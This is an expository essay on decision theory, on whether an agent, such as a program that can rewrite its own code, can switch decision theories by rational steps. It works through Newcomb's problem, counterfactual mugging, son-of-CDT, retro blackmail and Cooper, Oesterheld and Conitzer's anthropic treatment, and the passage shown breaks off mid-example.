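# How an agent can change its decision theory by rational steps

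## What it means to change decision theory by rational steps

A decision procedure is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, aims and options and returns a choice. Decision theory is the study of which rule a rational agent should follow, and philosophers have proposed several that return different choices for the same problem. Most agents simply use the procedure they have, but some can choose a new one. A program with access to its own source code can rewrite the part that picks its actions, and a person who reads philosophy can reason her way from one rule to another, though less precisely. Choosing a new procedure is itself a decision, and the agent has to make it using the old procedure.

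Suppose an agent that follows one decision theory finds that it would do better with another. Can it switch by steps that are each rational, and rational by which standard? The successor is the agent that acts after the change, whether it is the same machine with new code or a new machine that the old one built. An agent may follow a transition procedure after leaving the old theory and before adopting the new one.

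### Two problems that separate the theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has since left. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

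An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on its performing that act. If it learned that it had one-boxed, it would be 99% sure that the million is in box B, so with utility measured in dollars, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it learned that it had two-boxed, it would be 99% sure that box B is empty, so two-boxing is worth only $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, and the agent therefore takes one box.

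An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Nothing it does now can alter the prediction, so it uses the same probability q that box B is full for both acts. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor's 99% accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, but it greatly affects the average payoff, which is $11,000 for the CDT agent and $990,000 for a one-boxer. A CDT agent that understands the problem can work out these averages too. With these payoffs, the one-boxer's average is higher whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

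Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories whose followers choose as if they were fixing the output of their own algorithm wherever anyone runs it or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory belongs to this family, compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. When an LDT agent imagines two-boxing, it imagines the prediction changing to match. It therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box.

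LDT and EDT agree here for different reasons, and they disagree when an act is only a symptom. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading of EDT, the agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke. Unlike a predictor, a lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so the functional agent has no reason to suppose that the lesion varies with its choice.

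A different puzzle concerns what an agent should do with information it already has. Nesov devised it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport retell it with smaller sums in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

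Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, because they have updated on heads and paying would now only lose them $10. Before the toss, however, an agent disposed to pay could expect 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, while an agent disposed to refuse could expect nothing. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays, because it chooses what it would have wanted to be committed to before its observations. In Nesov's original version, the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it cannot have made a contract or vow in advance, and whatever makes it pay must already be part of how it makes decisions.

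UDT is in the LDT family. Dai (2009) introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* by asking the reader to imagine being an algorithm that has its own source code and a string recording all its memories and perceptions, and must choose an output. In his first version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses only its response to its current observation. In UDT 1.1, it chooses a whole policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make.

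### What "stronger" can mean

An agent that changes its procedure usually hopes to end up with a stronger one, and the word covers at least three different things.

The simplest reason to change decision procedures is that the new one earns more over some class of problems. The class has to be specified, since EDT earns more than CDT on Newcomb's problem and less on the smoking lesion. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) constructs an agent called Gloria to be unbeatable over one class. She knows how the payoffs depend on the kind of decision an agent makes, finds the kind with the highest expected payoff, and decides that way. He notes that this does not yet make her rational and shows only that such an agent is possible.

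A procedure can also be stronger because it chooses a whole policy rather than a single act. With two possible observations and two acts available after each, an agent that waits and then picks an act compares two options, while an agent that picks a policy compares four. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that the policy-chooser cannot do worse as a result, because it can always adopt the policy of responding as an updating agent would, whereas the updating agent cannot always imitate the policy-chooser. The argument requires both agents to be scored before the observations come in. If they are scored after the coin has landed heads, the policy-chooser is $10 poorer.

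Agents that act on proofs can also be stronger in what they can prove. Such an agent takes an action only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action meets its goal. A successor with more axioms can prove more, so it has more actions available. This does not imply that it earns more, because an added axiom may be false, and by Löb's theorem a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that even its own theorems are true.

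### Three standards for a step

The most natural demand on a step is approval by the current procedure: the step must be the best option by the lights of the procedure now in force. Newcomb's problem, seen in advance, shows how a procedure can approve its own replacement. Yudkowsky has a causal agent compare two options before the predictor makes her move. It can leave its code alone, or it can add a clause that reads, roughly, "except in Newcomb's problem, where I take only box B". At that point the rewrite causes her to fill the box. With a 99% predictor the agent expects $990,000 from the rewrite and $11,000 from staying as it is, so it rewrites itself on purely causal grounds. (This patch is the simplest rewrite that works; son-of-CDT, the successor a causal agent would design with a free hand, is a stranger thing.)

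Approval of this sort depends on which modifications the agent could choose from. Demski and colleagues say that an earlier stage of an agent trusts a later stage when the earlier one has no preference for modifying the later one. They add that such a claim is meaningful only for a stated set of possible modifications. An agent may be content with its successor because none of the available modifications would have improved it.

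Approval by the new procedure requires that the successor, judging by its own rule, not want to undo the step or change further. This requirement is weak on its own. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. Offered a list of decision theories, it keeps "alphabetical" because nothing on the list comes earlier. An agent that places immense value on thinking exactly as it does now is also stable, for an equally poor reason.

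The performance standard requires the successor to do at least as well as its predecessor over a stated class of problems. This does not depend on the agent's own opinion, and an observer with a table of payoffs could check it.

These standards can conflict, as Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose the causal agent first considers rewriting itself after the predictor has left. It calculates that switching to one-boxing now would lose it $1,000, whatever box B holds, so it rejects the step under its current procedure. Yet agents who make that late switch average $990,000, provided the predictor foresees late switches as accurately as everything else, so the step is a great improvement by the performance standard.

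Suppose the agent acts early enough but adds only the narrow clause about Newcomb's problem. Its current procedure approves the change if it expects no other such problem, and its earnings go up on Newcomb's problem and stay the same elsewhere. But the new agent is still a causal agent everywhere else. Suppose it then learns that it will face another standard case, Parfit's hitchhiker. It will soon be stranded in a desert, where a driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue it only if it is going to pay her $1,000 once it is safe in the city. A causal agent would not pay after the rescue, and the driver can tell, so the patched agent will want to change itself again. It therefore fails the standard of approval by the new procedure. A causal agent that turned itself into the alphabetical chooser would pass that standard but very few others. It would do no worse than before in Newcomb's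 problem, but only because "both" comes before "one" in the alphabet, so it would still take both boxes.

Decision theorists have long disputed which of these verdicts bears on rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, and they count it against CDT that a causal agent would abandon it at the first opportunity. Causal theorists reply, in a line Yudkowsky quotes from Gibbard and Harper, that if someone richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. On their view, the payoffs don't show who chose well. Joyce illustrates this reply with Rachel, who takes both boxes but admits she wishes she were the type to refuse one. She envies the refuser's options, which she can do without endorsing the refuser's choice.

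Joyce's answer shows that Rachel doesn't contradict herself once the boxes are filled. It is less helpful to an agent that still has time to become the refusing type, because Rachel's own reasoning implies that the agent should become that type. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that a rational agent may plan to do one thing and then rightly prefer another when it has to choose.

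### Fair problems

Claims about a decision theory's performance or stability mean little unless they are restricted to a class of problems. Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000, and will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order. It monitors thoughts directly, so choosing box A in order to save the daughter does not work. A parent who could edit her own decision procedure should install the alphabetical rule for that one occasion, and Yudkowsky would think less of a procedure that forbade it. But the case is not evidence that choosing alphabetically is a good way to decide.

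A fair problem is one whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on how it computes its choice. The superintelligence's offer is unfair in this sense. Newcomb's problem is fair in the form above, because the predictor considers only whether the agent will take one box, not why. Nozick's original version is not quite fair, because in a footnote he had the predictor leave box B empty for anyone who was going to decide by flipping a coin, which penalises a method of deciding.

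A causal theorist can count fewer problems as fair. Yudkowsky distinguishes action-determined problems, whose payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed, from decision-determined ones, whose payoffs may also depend on what the agent is going to decide. No agent outperforms a causal agent on action-determined problems, but Newcomb's problem isn't one of them. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* makes a similar distinction but counts more problems as fair. For an agent that updates, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on its behaviour given the observations it actually got; for an updateless agent, the payoff may depend on its behaviour under any observation. Counterfactual mugging is fair only by the second standard, since the $100 on tails depends on what the agent would do after heads. Much of the dispute over CDT is repeated here in the choice of which class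 of problems to use.

Results about stability need some such restriction because, for any decision procedure, there is a possible problem in which someone pays agents to stop using it. No procedure is therefore stable across all possible problems. Demski and colleagues make fairness an explicit premise of their theorems, which means that the agent must expect the same utility from any two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour once every self-modification has taken effect. An environment that punished programs for being written in C++ rather than Python would violate this premise.

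A general definition is still missing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona, a functional agent, would act. Its rules refer only to actions, yet Fiona always loses and agents with other theories may win. It seems that one should test a causal agent against a copy of himself instead, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no principled way to translate one game into the other. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) offers a more formal starting point. It gives each part of the environment that responds to the agent its own policy, defined as a function of the agent's policy. This makes the dependence precise but doesn't obviously exclude Fiona's game, where the copy's policy would be a constant.

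### Where the question arose

Economists call an agent dynamically inconsistent if it makes plans that it will later want to overturn without having learned anything new. In 2010, Yudkowsky extended the idea from plans to algorithms. He called a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent that uses it wishes for a different one, but the phenomenon was already known. Soares and Fallenstein trace the description of CDT as "unstable under reflection", or "not self-recommending", to Skyrms in 1982 and Meacham in 2010. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he knew of no formal way to compute the expected utility of one abstract decision algorithm against another, a limit that still shapes the subject. He could therefore demonstrate reflective inconsistency only in particular problems, by working out what each algorithm would do there.

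In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the question for agents that reason by proof, and called it tiling. A property tiles if an agent that has it does not want to remove it from its later selves, so the property repeats through time like a tile across a floor. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to their work. Demski and colleagues have since turned to agents that maximise expected utility, and they sketch tiling theorems for both versions of UDT.

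## A causal decision theorist rewrites itself before a prediction

A causal agent that expects to meet Newcomb's problem but no similar problems needs only a one-line patch. An agent that doesn't know which predictors or copies it will meet needs a general rule, and Soares and Fallenstein worked out which rule a causal agent would choose. Their main example involves an agent and its copy, with no predictor.

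### Before and after the copying

The agent and its copy play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each player cares only about its own payoff and either cooperates or defects without hearing from the other. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Both players run the same deterministic program, so they must make the same move. A CDT agent still treats the copy's move as unaffected by its own. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so the agent defects. The copy defects for the same reason, and each gets 1.

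Soares and Fallenstein then give the agent two chances to rewrite itself. At t=1 it can change its code, and at t=2 someone copies it. At t=3 the original and the copy can each change their own code, and at t=4 they play.

At t=1, whatever the agent writes into its code will end up in the copy too. This is ordinary causation, because the copying process reads the code. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both players will cooperate and the agent will get 2. If it leaves its code alone, both will defect and the agent will get 1. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite.

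Suppose the agent misses that chance and considers the same rewrite at t=3. The copy now exists separately, so changes to the agent's own code won't affect it. The agent values the rewrite at 2p and keeping its present code at 2p + 1, so it rejects the rewrite. The copy rejects it by the same reasoning, but the agent gives no weight to the fact that their choices match.

A rewrite at t=1 must still hold at t=3, so the new code has to govern later self-modifications as well as the agent's move in the game. If the agent still used causal reasoning to decide on later rewrites, it would switch back to defecting as soon as it could.

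The example also assumes that neither player can tell which of them is the original. Otherwise, a selfish agent at t=1 would do even better with code that makes the original defect and the copy cooperate, since it would then collect 3. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares (2014) handles this in a similar game between a red and a green player by requiring the program to be colour-blind.

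### The rule a causal agent chooses

The agent has the same preferences at t=1 and t=3 but reaches opposite conclusions. Soares and Fallenstein trace the difference to how it constructs counterfactuals. A CDT agent takes its causal model of the world, sets its present act to some value, and works out the effects. The act can affect the copy's code at t=1 but not at t=3. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals. A CDT agent's optimization target changes over time even if its preferences don't.

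The agent can foresee this drift at t=1 and expects to lose by it, so it has a causal reason to prevent the drift. Their general answer is therefore that a CDT agent at time t rewrites itself to optimise forever after by the causal counterfactuals constructed at t. In each later choice, the successor does what the agent at t would have wanted to cause it to do in that situation.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives an informal version in which the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. Its successor, son-of-CDT, follows "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". It cooperates with a clone made after 7am but defects against one made earlier, even if the earlier clone also gained the power to rewrite itself at 7am and wrote exactly the same code. The agent doesn't need a list of the problems ahead,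 because the rule covers any predictor or copy it might meet.

The relevant time is when the predictor got its information, which may be well before it makes the prediction. If the agent rewrites itself after a 6am scan but before a 9am prediction based on that scan, the predictor counts as early, even though it hasn't predicted anything yet.

An agent that can't edit its code may try to get the same result another way. In Arbital's example, a causal agent that knows a predictor is coming might pay an assistant $100, or even $100,000, to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. Once the predictor has gone, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed box B was empty.

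### Two predictors, one rewrite

Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7am and then plays Newcomb's problem twice, with the usual payoffs, against different predictors. The early predictor scans the agent at 6am and the late predictor at 8am. Both fill their boxes at 9am. Each expects the rewrite and is right 99% of the time about what the rewritten agent will do.

For the late predictor, the agent's choice of code at 7am causes the prediction, so the agent writes code that one-boxes.

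The agent assumes that its choice of code makes no difference to the early predictor's prediction. It therefore expects code that two-boxes to earn $1,000 more, whatever probability q it gives to this predictor filling box B. The agent writes that code, the predictor almost always foresees this, and the average payoff is $11,000.

The table compares three possible successors. The last column uses q = 0.01, which is accurate for an agent that knows it is about to install son-of-CDT.

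| Successor | Average from early predictor | Average from late predictor | Actual total | Total the causal agent expects at 7am |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| LDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 | $1,000,000 |

The agent correctly forecasts its own earnings. Its only possible error is in its forecast for LDT, the successor it rejects. It expects LDT to earn $1,000 less than son-of-CDT, but agents that install LDT earn $979,000 more on average.

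This step does surprisingly well by the usual standards. The causal agent approves of it almost by definition, since son-of-CDT is whatever that agent would most like to become. The successor approves of it too. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents that the successor builds will treat the same moment as special, so it has no reason to move the cutoff. In the example, the successor also earns far more than its predecessor against the late predictor and the same against the early one. In the discussion under his post, Soares says the real trouble with CDT is that the agent settles on a bad solution that is much more stable, not that CDT itself is unstable.

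These verdicts assume that the later problems are fair and that the agent is right about what its rewrite will cause.

The agent can check the comparison at 7am with simple arithmetic, but its successor may find it harder to tell when a predictor scanned it. Suppose the successor gives probability s to a scan after 7am. One-boxing gains it $979,000 if the scan came after 7am and costs it $1,000 if not, so it one-boxes whenever s is above about 0.1%. Son-of-CDT therefore differs from LDT in this game only when it is nearly certain that the scan came before 7am. The longer a causal agent waits to rewrite itself, the more predictors scan it before the rewrite, and rewriting later doesn't recover what it would have gained by one-boxing with them.

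### Retro blackmail

With some predictors, an agent cannot rewrite itself early enough. Soares and Fallenstein show this with two blackmail problems. The simpler one involves a rich trading program and a researcher who can accurately predict what programs will do from their code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the program and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the program can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the program will pay.

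Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this and so releases the virus. If the agent sees the danger before the researcher gets its code, it can easily avoid it by rewriting itself to refuse to pay. The researcher then reads the new code and does not release the virus.

In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows the agent will have this chance and uses the original code to predict what it will do. If the agent would commit itself to refusing, the researcher will predict this and leave it alone, and the agent will lose nothing.

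A causal agent doesn't make the commitment. It regards the researcher's prediction as a fact about another instance of itself, one that its present choice can't influence, and it considers two cases:

- If the predicted instance commits to refusing, the researcher won't release the virus, and it makes no difference whether the real agent commits.
- If the predicted instance doesn't commit, the researcher will release the virus, and an agent that has committed to refusing will lose $150 million where it could have lost $100 million.

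The commitment never helps and might cost $50 million, so the agent leaves it out. The researcher predicts this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

The agent would even pay to avoid the patch. If it assigns probability r to the predicted instance being unpatched, it should be willing to pay up to r × $50 million to stay unpatched. Soares and Fallenstein note that r can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and that the agent would then pay $49 million. After also paying the researcher, it would have lost $149 million, while an agent that accepted the patch for free would have lost nothing.

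Giving the agent the chance to rewrite itself earlier doesn't help. The original code existed before the agent made any choice, so no rewrite could causally affect what that code was. A causal agent would therefore turn down the patch even if the researcher had not yet obtained the code. Son-of-CDT inherits this flaw, so it still pays.

Choosing whole policies isn't enough either. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT that picks the policy with the best causal consequences before it considers its observations. This agent refuses to pay in the ordinary blackmail problem but still pays in the retro version. To refuse there, an agent must reason that the predicted instance runs the same algorithm, will consider the same patch and will reach the same conclusion. They want a decision theory that supports this argument, but they admit that nobody has yet given a fully satisfactory account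 of the counterfactuals it needs.

How much this matters depends on who can see the original code. A commenter on Soares's post argues that self-modifying CDT is provably optimal when the agent has accurate beliefs and the world can read its mind but not its initial state. The commenter adds that UDT's optimality claim also needs restrictions, including a correct prior over possible universes. The comparison is reasonable, but requiring a hidden initial state excludes ordinary cases. A program's author usually keeps the original code, and a retro blackmailer needs only that. Another participant notes that an agent may meet a predictor before it has a chance to rewrite itself.

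### Would a causal agent choose full LDT?

Some people doubt the 7am formula. Suppose a causal agent wants as many paperclips as possible and can hand control to son-of-CDT, to a full LDT agent or to nobody. The LDT successor would gain more resources from predictors with old information, and so would make more paperclips, but only if the causal agent chooses it. The doubters accept that a causal agent would never bind itself to act like an LDT agent about correlations that already exist, but they argue that it might still build a successor that does.

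This argument uses "bring about" in a sense that a causal agent rejects. The agent ranks successors by what would follow if the early predictions stayed the same, and on that assumption an LDT successor earns less. The distinction between binding oneself and building a successor doesn't support the argument either, because an agent that can rewrite all its code is in effect choosing a successor at every step, and CDT gives no special weight to whether the change happens inside or outside the agent. If a causal agent would build a pure LDT successor, it would also rewrite itself into one.

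The objection works if launching a successor makes predictors look again. Suppose the early predictor discards its 6am scan whenever it meets a new agent, and examines that agent before filling the box. The launch then affects the prediction, so the causal agent will want a successor that one-boxes. But this result is specific to that problem, where the new examination turns the early predictor into a late one. The 7am formula still applies to predictors that keep using their old information.

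A related disagreement concerns how finely the agent can specify its successor. One could imagine a causal agent that chooses between whole theories and doesn't manage the new algorithm's individual decisions. If the only options in the two-predictor example are to stay with CDT or adopt LDT, the agent adopts LDT. It expects to gain $979,000 from the late predictor and to give up $1,000 with the early one, so LDT comes out $978,000 ahead whatever q is. The early predictor will foresee this too, and will probably fill the box. A causal agent therefore rejects LDT only if it can add an exception for old information. With a free hand it will always add the exception, because by its own calculation the exception is worth $1,000. (Whether it could still reach LDT through further steps is a separate question.)

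A causal agent might also one-box if the predictor works by running a perfect simulation of it, because the agent may be unsure whether it is the simulation. Suppose it gives this a probability of 50% and cares only about what the real agent receives. One-boxing then has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to fill the box, so a causal agent will one-box. *Can you control the past?* argues that this can't rescue CDT in general. A selfish simulation that expects to be shut down has no reason to care about the real agent's money. Some predictors might use the agent's genes, for example, instead of a simulation. And an agent that knows which of two twins it is will still defect against the other.

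### Is it a mistake to hold the past fixed?

Causal theorists can accept all these results and still deny that the agent has made a mistake. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never face a similar situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, because this person is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that he can't prove this to someone with the opposite intuition.

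On this view, an agent's wish to rewrite itself doesn't refute CDT. *Can you control the past?* argues against CDT, but it gives the two-boxer's reply that in the right circumstances it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything. Schwarz treats how to design an agent as an engineering question, separate from what it is rational to do in a given situation.

He adds a case in which an agent does worse by treating the past as if it depended on his choice. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so the theory recommends having them. A causal decision theorist in his position would stay childless and have a much better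 life.

Arbital defends LDT partly by questioning what it means to hold the past fixed. We can't inspect alternative worlds because none exist, so a rule for imagining what would happen if one acted differently can't be false the way an ordinary factual claim can. Arbital also argues that CDT is factually wrong about the act the agent does take. If two thirds of people one-box, a causal agent that doesn't yet know its own choice estimates that two-boxing is worth about $667,667. It then two-boxes and gets $1,000 from a predictor that is never wrong. This argument has little force in Newcomb's problem, because the agent can correct its estimate once it knows what it will do, and two-boxing will still look $1,000 better.

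The defence of CDT is most persuasive when the boxes are already full or the threat has already arrived. The causal theorist can't appeal to either fact at 7am, when the early predictor hasn't yet filled a box and the retro blackmailer hasn't yet released a virus. The defence is harder to accept then, because the agent has to hold fixed the result of a prediction that nobody may have made yet. A causal theorist can consistently do this, since someone will calculate the prediction from old code, which nothing the agent does now will alter.

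Schwarz suggests changing what the agent cares about rather than its decision theory. A causal agent with enough pride would rather suffer than give in to a blackmailer, and one that cared about its twin would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He would build such an agent for a world like ours, though he accepts that it would still two-box. Pride could also work against the retro blackmailer, but only if the engineer put it into the original code. A causal agent built without pride would not install it later, because it would calculate that pride, like the patch, could only cost it money.

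## Going through an intermediate procedure

A causal agent that can choose any decision procedure rejects LDT because it calculates that it would do slightly better with an exception for old predictions. It might still reach LDT by first adopting another procedure that would then lead it to adopt LDT. Each change would have to be rational according to the procedure the agent was using at the time.

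### Why a causal agent stops short of LDT

Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent's chosen successor still does badly in problems that began before the rewrite. They calculate that in retro blackmail, a causal agent might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the patch that would protect it. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7am and will later play n Newcomb problems, with the usual payoffs, against predictors who scanned it before then. The agent treats their predictions as fixed, so it expects LDT to earn $1,000 less than son-of-CDT in each problem by leaving the smaller box behind, or n × $1,000 less in all. Against predictors who scan the agent after 7am, the two successors act alike.

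An intermediate procedure doesn't change this calculation. If the agent expects the procedure it adopts at 7am to switch to LDT at 8am, it expects to be using LDT when it opens the boxes, so it again expects to lose n × $1,000. If the agent adopts son-of-CDT at 7am, it keeps using the counterfactuals constructed at 7am, so it makes the same calculation and rejects LDT too.

More generally, a chain of procedures is itself a program, which follows one rule until 8am and a different rule afterwards. An agent that can write any program could install that one in a single step. Going through an intermediate procedure can therefore matter only if the agent has a limited choice of programs, fails to foresee where the chain leads, or changes the standard by which it judges the result along the way.

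A limited choice can lead a causal agent to LDT. In the game with one early and one late predictor, an agent that can choose only between CDT and LDT picks LDT. Suppose the agent is then unexpectedly offered son-of-CDT, still before the late predictor's scan. It now reasons as an LDT agent and declines, because it calculates that the change would cost it $979,000 against the early predictor. If the offers had come in the opposite order, the agent would have adopted son-of-CDT and then declined LDT to save $1,000. Both procedures are stable, so the agent keeps whichever one it is offered first.

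### Approved steps can lead somewhere bad

An agent that doesn't look ahead can approve every step and still end up worse off by its original standard. Suppose there are three procedures, P1, P2 and P3, with made-up values. Judged by P1, keeping P1 is worth 10, having P2 for good is worth 12, and having P3 for good is worth 8. Judged by P2, keeping P2 is worth 12 and switching to P3 is worth 15. An agent that starts with P1 compares 12 with 10 and adopts P2. It then compares 15 with 12 and adopts P3. Judged by P1, the result is worth only 8, less than the 10 the agent would have had by keeping P1.

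The agent could avoid this by foreseeing the whole chain. If it knows that P2 will lead it to adopt P3, it values the switch to P2 at 8 and keeps P1, which gives it 10. It would have got 12 if it had adopted P2 and kept it. Foreseeing the chain also requires the agent to predict what a procedure it has never used will recommend, which may be hard if P2 is more sophisticated than P1.

Alternatively, the agent could lock its successor by removing its power to rewrite itself. A perfect lock is worth 2 to the agent while it follows P1, since it raises the outcome from 10 to 12. Once the agent follows P2, escaping from the lock is worth 3. So an agent that would pay up to 2 for the lock turns into one that would pay up to 3 to break it. If the lock fails with probability f, the first step is worth 12 − 4f by the original standard, which beats staying put as long as f is below one half. The locked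 successor still fails the standard of approval by the new procedure, and it can't correct any mistakes its predecessor built in. (Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it foresees its own later choices, and resolute if it keeps to its plan without needing a lock.)

Looking ahead can also justify a step that seems bad in isolation. Suppose instead that, judged by P1, having P3 for good is worth 14 and having P2 for good is worth only 9, and that the agent can't write P3 itself. A short-sighted agent keeps P1, while one that looks ahead adopts P2 because P2 will then build P3. This works only if the agent already wants the final procedure, and a causal agent that could have son-of-CDT doesn't want LDT.

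### New evidence and new mathematics

Ordinary evidence, such as a clue about when a predictor scanned the agent, usually changes what son-of-CDT does without changing its rule. Evidence could also remove the agent's objection to LDT. If the agent became sure that nobody would ever base a prediction on information from before 7am, n would be zero and the agent would lose nothing by adopting LDT. Any small advantage, such as shorter code, would then be enough for it to switch. But it would have to be sure that no copy of its old code survived, and LDT and son-of-CDT would no longer differ in any problem the agent expected to face.

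Learning mathematics is a harder case, because an agent that calculates for longer may change its mind without observing anything new about the world. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, abramdemski (2015) argues informally that this would push a causal agent towards logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if an algorithm returned a given output. He divides the move away from CDT into two changes, choosing updatelessly and comparing options by logical counterfactuals. The agent starts to choose updatelessly for the familiar reason that it would have wanted to commit itself in advance. He explains the change in counterfactuals with a story about a bet.

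Sandy chooses updatelessly but doesn't use logical counterfactuals. Omega can offer her bets at favourable odds on digits of pi so far along that neither of them can do better than chance without a long computation. Omega can't force her to pay if she loses, but it can predict perfectly whether she would, and it offers the bet only if she would. With a physical coin, Sandy would pay, because the best policy before the toss included paying. With a digit of pi, the computation that shows she has lost also adds to her mathematical knowledge. When she recalculates her policy, she can rule out the case in which she won, so paying now looks like a pure loss. Omega foresees that she would refuse to pay, so it never offers her the bet.

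abramdemski concludes that Sandy would want to freeze the mathematical estimates she uses to choose her policy. She would still do the computation, but she would treat its result as she treats any other observation, and her policy would specify in advance what to do after each possible result, including results that are in fact mathematically impossible. He concedes that he hasn't fully specified Sandy's algorithm and that Omega may be imposing its own notion of counterfactuals on her. He thinks a more general argument meets both worries: any agent that keeps revising the estimates behind its policy will make plans that it later overturns, and will want to prevent this.

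This story doesn't take a causal agent past the 7am cutoff. Sandy gains from the change because Omega examines her afterwards. If Omega decided whom to bet with from an old scan, a causal agent would see nothing to gain by becoming trustworthy. The story also supports something narrower than LDT, since Sandy has to keep to a policy after learning more mathematics but doesn't have to think of her choice as determining what a copy of her does.

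### New beliefs about where one is

A causal agent that cares about the real agent's money may one-box if it thinks it might be the predictor's simulation. With the usual payoffs, any probability above about 0.1% is enough. The same belief would remove the obstacle at 7am, because if the agent might be in the early predictor's simulation of that morning's rewrite, its choice of code might still cause the prediction.

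In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how far this idea extends. They look for beliefs about one's own location that would lead CDT to endorse the ex ante optimal policy. This is the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated before the problem begins and conditional on the agent having that policy.

In one of their examples, the predictor is only 75% accurate. Judged in advance, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. The predictor could achieve this accuracy by tossing a coin, simulating the agent on tails, and filling the box at random on heads. The agent's probability of being the simulation should then be a quarter or a third, depending on how copies are counted, which is an old dispute. CDT recommends one-boxing at either probability, and would do so even at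 much lower ones. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer mostly use the rule that gives a third, which makes the probability of being in a given situation proportional to the expected number of copies of the agent in it.

Many predictors don't run simulations, and a twin certainly doesn't. They prove that CDT can nevertheless endorse the ex ante optimal policy whenever the environment's response is a differentiable function of the agent's policy, meaning roughly that it changes smoothly. The agent has to give some probability to being each part of the world that responds to it, with more weight on the parts that respond more strongly to small changes in its policy. "Endorse" here means that the policy is ratifiable: if the agent expects to follow it, no single act looks causally better than what the policy prescribes. With these beliefs, a policy π is ratifiable exactly when

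∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every action a.

In words, shifting the policy slightly towards any one action must not raise expected utility, to first order. The best policy always passes this test, but bad policies can pass it too. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the method with a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora wakes twice and chooses each time, with no memory of the other awakening, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

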